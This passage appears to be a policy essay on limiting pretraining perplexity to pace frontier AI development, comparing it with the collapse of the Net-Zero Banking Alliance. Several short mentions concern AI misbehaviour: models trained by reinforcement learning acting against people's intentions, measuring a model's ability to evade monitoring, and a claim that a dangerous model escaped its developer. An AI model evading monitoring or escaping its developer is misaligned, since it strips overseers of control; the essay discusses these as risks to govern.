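Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture what the model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but on a broader measure of ability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 on the broader measure, compared with o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

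Companies could also game the measure while giving up almost nothing. For example, a developer could make a model multiply the probability of every real word by 5/6 and give the remainder to a meaningless symbol. Its perplexity would rise from 5 to 6, but anyone who ignored the symbol would have the same model as before. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

A limit on pretraining could lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

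Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture the effects of later training and had proposed using it alongside other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would cover more of the danger but also give the companies more results to dispute.

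Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also warn, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, that companies could keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then catch up quickly if the limit ended or they chose to break it. The payoff from cheating, T in the compliance condition, would therefore rise the longer the agreement lasted. Larsen et al. still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party oversees it, because it would gain some time and the companies could improve the rules later.

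Publishing perplexity scores also has a commercial downside. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), acknowledges that the scores give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Both companies published them anyway, which is a small but real concession.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary agreement, with support from the UN. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set their own interim targets for 2030. Membership grew to more than 140 banks.

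American opponents treated the alliance as a possible antitrust violation. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks. Republicans in Congress investigated climate alliances as a "cartel", and Texas reviewed whether members could keep underwriting its public bonds. The banks stayed in for two more years, and the first left a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

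| Date | Who left |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs |
| Later in December | Wells Fargo, then Citigroup and Bank of America |
| 2–7 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley, then JPMorgan Chase |
| Later in January | Canada's six largest banks |
| February–March | Macquarie of Australia and several large Japanese banks |
| July–August | HSBC, Barclays and UBS |

In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's temperature goal, but banks kept leaving. Barclays said that with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. It suspended its activities in late August and closed on 3 October after a vote. The threat of legal trouble was enough to end the alliance, although no court had ruled that it broke competition law.

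The alliance may have had little effect even before it collapsed. Economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in 2024 that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to polluting sectors more than other banks had.

AI companies could leave a voluntary pact as easily as the banks could, and the same government could pressure most of the leading ones at once. Competition law might threaten AI companies even more than it did the banks. Each bank chose its own targets and could still compete for customers, whereas a shared limit on AI capability would directly restrict what the companies sell.

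AI companies also have more to lose by staying in an agreement when others leave. A bank that refuses a coal loan loses some business, but an AI company that stops development for a year might never catch up.

In other ways an AI pact would be easier to keep. There are only a few frontier developers, so they could watch one another more closely than 140 banks could. A coal loan does little direct harm to the bank that makes it, while a dangerous model can escape from its developer, as OpenAI has found. That gives a company some reason to be careful even if its rivals aren't.

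Governments could also support an AI pact. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. If Congress set the limit, American companies would not need a private agreement that might break competition law, and none of them could lawfully opt out. Chinese developers could still continue unless Beijing adopted a similar rule.
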